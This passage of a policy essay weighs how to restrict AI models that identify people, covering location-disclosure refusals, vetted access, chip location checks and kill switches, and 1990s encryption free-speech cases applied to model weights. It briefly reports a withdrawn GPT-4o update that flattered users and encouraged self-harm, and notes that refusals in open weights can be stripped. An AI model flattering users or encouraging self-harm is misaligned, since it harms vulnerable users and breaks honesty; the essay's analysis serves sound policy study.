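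Deciding what a model should refuse is also hard. A model can reasonably say where a photo of the Eiffel Tower was taken, but it should not reveal the location of a stranger's bedroom. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models' answers with human judgments of how precisely a model should locate each picture: almost not at all, to the country or city, or to the exact place. The models matched the human judgments only 28% to 47% of the time. Giving Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B a written privacy policy raised its rate only from 47.3% to 48.8%.

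Chen and colleagues did better by adjusting the model's internal calculations as it wrote each answer. Qwen3.5-4B then chose the right level 58.5% of the time, and the share of answers that revealed too much fell from 43.6% to 30.7%. But they assumed that users could not access the model's internals, so the method suits a hosted service and gives little protection once the weights are public.

The Clipper chip had a similar problem, even though its designers sealed the safeguard inside tamper-resistant hardware. Blaze bypassed the safeguard using only functions available to every user of the chip. Refusals in a downloaded model file are even less secure because no such hardware protects them.

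Safeguards that users can remove can still be worth including. A man who impulsively asks a phone app where his former girlfriend took a picture may give up when it refuses, particularly if he doesn't know that the app runs on an open model. Officials in the 1990s also cared most about what ordinary products did by default. The drawback is that honest users will meet mistaken refusals and are less likely to bother removing the safeguards.

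### Vetted access

Vetted access is a form of structured access. Applicants explain who they are and why they want to use the model. The developer keeps the weights and records what applicants do with the model.

The strongest objection to key escrow was that a thief who broke into a key-recovery center could read the messages of everyone whose keys it held. That objection does not apply to keeping an AI model closed. If a thief steals the model's weights, the public is at worst roughly where an open release would have left it, and no one relies on the secrecy of those weights to protect their messages or data. The service does store its customers' questions, which a thief could also steal, but people who never use it have no questions stored there.

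Vetting shares one of escrow's practical problems, because the developer has to tell a real newsroom from a stalker with a convincing website. Staff at a recovery center would have had to make the same kind of judgment about a police officer within two hours. The developer, however, can take weeks, start with a few customers, and close an account if it misjudged a customer.

The burden of applying for access falls mostly on people without an institution to vouch for them. A charity can send its registration papers, but a dissident may have no safe way to prove who she is. A woman who wants to check her own photographs shouldn't need to explain why. A developer could let anyone test pictures they had taken themselves, but it would then have to verify who took them.

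Vetted access also depends on keeping the weights from spreading. Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers who had agreed to restrictive terms, and someone soon put the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues add that all developers able to train a comparable model must agree on how to release it, because otherwise a malicious user will use whichever model is open.

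Vetting users is therefore most useful where closed models are well ahead of open ones, as they seem to be at recognizing writers from memory. But the companies with the strongest models mostly don't withhold that ability. Good face-matching models have been freely available for years, so vetting the users of another one would achieve very little.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining vetting with filtering. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. Face recognition already works much like this, and laws on data and use are meant to restrict the database.

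A developer can also limit access to a model before releasing it openly. Casper and colleagues cite an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open model that people download more than three million times a month. A few months of supervised use would at least give a developer a chance to notice that customers were using a new model to find people.

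Casper and colleagues describe two technical ways to release part of a model while keeping some control. In one, the user's computer runs most of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. This is slow because the two have to keep exchanging data, and if the hidden part is small, attackers can easily reconstruct it. In the other, the developer publishes an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, which is about the size of a face-matching model, but there is less left to protect by restricting face-matching models than other kinds.

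### Controls built into chips

Leading models run on specialized chips, many of them from Nvidia, so some people want to build controls into the chips. The simplest proposal is a location check to detect chips smuggled into China. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometers away.

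According to Reuters, Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centers for security. A bill planned by Representative Bill Foster would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring location-tracking technology. Foster and Senator Tom Cotton were among the lawmakers behind the proposed Chip Security Act.

A remote shut-off would go much further. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Nvidia denied this. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a fuller answer, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

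NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the Clipper chip "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia's chips are in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar, and the company says a built-in control would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Tom's Hardware took the statement as opposing location tracking too.

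The comparison with Clipper is fair for a mechanism that shuts chips off. Somebody would have to hold the secret that disables the chips, and a thief or hostile government that obtained it could stop the machines of people who had done nothing wrong. The owners could not remove the control. Nvidia describes Clipper itself less accurately. It mentions flaws that might have let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, but the flaw Blaze found let users block police access and did not expose anyone's calls.

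The comparison is much weaker for a location check, which cannot stop a chip or read what is on it. A thief who broke into such a system would learn where a company keeps its chips. That could matter for a secret data center, but it would be much less serious than stealing the keys to everyone's conversations.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have mainly answered trade associations, which had called the technology untested and asked for years of further review. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, replied that Nvidia itself had called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". Prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips, and chips already report their temperature and power use. The center also noted that the Trump administration's AI plan calls for exploring location checks. These are good reasons to think that a location check would be cheap and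 would work, but they are not arguments for a shut-off.

Chip controls would be easier to apply widely than escrow, because few companies can make advanced chips, whereas any good programmer could write an encryption program. But American companies could lose foreign customers over chip controls, as they might have over escrow. China's regulators acted on a suspicion that Nvidia denied, so they would probably be at least as worried about a control that American law required. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose the proposals as well as a technical one, because it wants to keep selling chips in China.

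A location check would do little to stop people from using a model to identify someone, since it shows only where a chip is. Gomes wants chips that can also prove what they are running, with limits on how much computing a user can do without that proof. He accepts that chips already in use would be a problem. Casper and colleagues consider a related idea, tying a released model to approved hardware, and think it could help only in niche cases.

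Even if such a chip could prove that a data center was running Kimi K3, the proof would not show whether a user had asked the model to summarize a forum thread or to name the person who started it. To find that out, the chip would have to inspect users' questions and report some of them to someone, and most of the objections to Clipper would then apply.

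## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

Advocates of open release often argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers model weights, because courts ruled in the 1990s that code is speech. Of the three men who sued over the encryption export rules that decade, only one won an appeal ruling that still stands, and it covers human-readable source code. The Supreme Court did not rule on any of the cases.

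### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several encryption programs. Officials replied that their rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and they classified it as a "defense article", a category that also includes tanks. Karn's web page about the case is subtitled "Only Americans Can Type!" because a foreigner could buy the book and type in the code.

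Karn lost two appeals within the State Department and sued. Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The arms export law barred courts from reviewing which items counted as weapons, and Richey called the danger of exporting the disk a "political question" for Congress and the president. Karn could still argue that the rules violated the Constitution, but Richey rejected that argument too.

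Richey used a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case of a man who burned his draft card. Under this test, known as intermediate scrutiny, a rule aimed at something other than speech can restrict speech as a side effect. The rule must serve an important government purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it may restrict speech no more than that purpose requires. Richey found that the export rules passed, so he did not have to decide whether source code was speech.

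In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* back to the lower court because President Clinton had just moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The January 2000 export rules then freed published source code, and Karn, the plaintiff, let the case end. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

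### Bernstein's four pages

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He built it around a hash function, which turns an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that this distinction was absurd, because anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption method. He left the hash function out of the code, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

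The State Department told Daniel Bernstein that he needed a license to publish his encryption code, and in 1993 it said the same about his academic paper. It exempted the paper only in June 1995, four months after he sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss Bernstein's suit in April 1996. The government argued that source code was conduct because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Patel answered in her opinion, which Mingo (1996) posted to Usenet as *960415.decision*, that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are speech even though they are useful too. The First Amendment also protects the music on a player-piano roll, even though the roll directs an instrument rather than a musician. She concluded that "source code is speech". At that stage she had to decide only whether Bernstein's claim was frivolous, so the rules he challenged stayed in force.

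In December 1996, Judge Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997, she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version of the rules.

### Permission before publication

A prior restraint stops people from publishing something, whereas an ordinary law punishes them afterward if what they published was illegal. American judges are especially suspicious of rules that make people get a license before they speak. Applicants may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the officials, and abuses are hard to detect because the public never sees what the officials suppressed. The Supreme Court therefore set out three safeguards in a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*:

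1. The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The official must go to court to stop publication, and must prove the case there.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges agreed with Patel that the encryption rules were unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application, but it could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges considered hardly any limit, and applicants could not appeal to a court. An official could therefore have refused a mathematician a license because he disliked her politics. Software companies had told the National Research Council that they had good reason not to criticize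 the officials in public.

The government replied that it was concerned with what the code did, not the ideas in it. Judge Betty Fletcher rejected the suggestion that any function, however small, could remove protection from everything else in the code. She wrote in a footnote that, if that were the law, the Supreme Court would have begun its analysis of O'Brien's draft card burning by asking whether the fire had kept him warm.

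Fletcher also stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software surely expresses nothing, and the court gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than read it, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech. He thought Bernstein might still have a good claim about his own research.

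The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months later, on September 30, 1999, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Before they could do so, the government changed the rules, and the case went back to Patel. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. According to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (cr.yp.to, 2003), the lawyer said that officials did not want researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm".

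Patel dismissed the case in 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says she found Bernstein lacked standing to sue, while cr.yp.to says she found the dispute premature. She did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional, and she told Bernstein he could return if the government threatened him. The best-known of the three cases therefore produced no appeals court ruling that binds other courts.

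### Junger and the ruling that stands

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a license. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but he would need one for the electronic version if any of that code was controlled.

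In *Junger v. Daley* (1998), Judge James Gwin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio accepted that source code "may occasionally be expressive" but held that exporting it "is not protected conduct", because nearly everyone who receives it wants it for what it does. This holding is narrower than the common summary of the ruling, that code is not speech. Gwin wrote that a recipe only gives a cook instructions, whereas source code performs the task it describes. He found that the export rules passed intermediate scrutiny, and that the government's interest in limiting encryption was no less important even if foreigners could already get some of it.

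In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit appeal judges reversed Gwin's decision. They compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because programmers exchange ideas in source code, the First Amendment protects it. A court then considers what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges added that national security can sometimes outweigh the interest in free speech.

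They did not say whether it did so in this case. The Commerce Department had just changed its rules, so they sent the case back to Gwin. Junger then settled. He said on LinuxSecurity that he did not want to risk his victory on appeal. The decision still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It supports the claim that source code is speech, but not the claim that the government is barred from restricting it.

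### From source code to weights

Published model weights are information that other people learn from. Researchers use them to test safeguards and to work out which pixels a face cloak should change. Patel's player piano is the most helpful comparison, because hardly anyone reads weights or piano rolls by eye. But a roll carries a tune that somebody composed, whereas a face-matching model's weights result from training, and it is hard to say what message the developer is sending through them.

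Model weights are much harder to read than the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program. At 500 numbers a page, a face-matching model with 100 million parameters would fill 200,000 pages, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them. The Ninth Circuit judges protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Weights are closer to object code, and those judges gave no opinion on whether object code is protected.

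Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, relied on this difference in a 2024 *Lawfare* article arguing that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. That position leaves room for exceptions. A researcher who released a small model to prove that its safeguards were useless would be making a point, as Bernstein was with Snuffle, and a court might protect that release without protecting all others.

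One good reply from supporters of open release is that people can study information without reading it line by line. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records for marketing, even though those records were only data about what doctors had prescribed. Researchers use software to study weights, much as the buyers used it to study those records.

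The second reply is that the First Amendment can protect the tools people use to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A language model can help someone write a pamphlet, so a limit on releasing it might restrict speech even if the weights are not speech. This argument is weaker if a model's output is not speech either. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The argument also offers little protection to a face-matching model, which produces only a score for how alike two faces are. It is stronger for a general model that can write pamphlets and also identify who wrote anonymous ones.

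### Programs that do something forbidden

Later cases suggest that courts may allow restrictions on a program even if it counts as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York considered DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, under a 1998 copyright law for posting the program online. The court agreed that the program was speech, but it upheld an order against posting or linking to it because the law was aimed at what the program did, not at what programmers could learn from it.

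The next dispute involved the same arms export rules that had covered Snuffle. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for 3D-printing a plastic gun. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let the group repost the files while its lawsuit continued, without deciding whether they were speech. One judge dissented and called the government's action a prior restraint. The government settled in 2018, and several states then sued to keep the files offline.

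If courts treat weights as speech, the outcome will depend largely on how the government restricts them. A licensing system would be open to the objections that succeeded in *Bernstein*. The 2018 law behind today's export controls still exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review, as the encryption rules did. Officials could try to justify a prior restraint by proving that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. They did not attempt this for encryption, and they would struggle to prove it for a model that stalkers are the most likely to misuse.

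A law that banned the release of certain models outright would be more like the one Corley broke. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government would have to prove that the ban would reduce a real harm. That would be difficult for face matching, since good models have been freely available for years. It would be easier for a model that recognizes writers from memory as well as the best closed models do, because nobody can download one yet. Gwin would have excused the government from much of this burden, since he did not think availability elsewhere weakened its case.

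### When the model identifies people

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit identification models than it was to limit encryption, and the law already restricts some uses of true information. When people sued Clearview AI under the Illinois law that requires consent for face scans, the company argued that it had a First Amendment right to analyze public photographs. In 2021 an Illinois judge let the ACLU's suit continue. She accepted that free speech was at stake but found that the consent rule passed intermediate scrutiny.

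That ruling concerned a company that had scanned people's faces. A programmer who publishes a face-matching model may not have scanned anyone in Illinois, and the model file contains no list of names. American courts are also much more reluctant to punish people for publishing true facts than for how they collected them. In 1989 the Supreme Court sided with a Florida newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, because the paper had lawfully obtained it from a police report. Laws against stalking or collecting face data without consent are therefore more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a ban on publishing models.

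The government could also argue that limiting models that unmask anonymous writers would protect those writers' speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. That decision protects anonymous writers only from the state, but a legislature could cite the same interest to justify protecting them from private individuals too.

Fletcher's withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* offers some support for this argument. She wrote that limits on encryption might threaten the right to speak anonymously, and worried about people being watched "by our government, by criminals, or by our neighbors". Anyone citing her opinion to defend the release of a model that unmasks anonymous writers would need to explain why that concern no longer applies.
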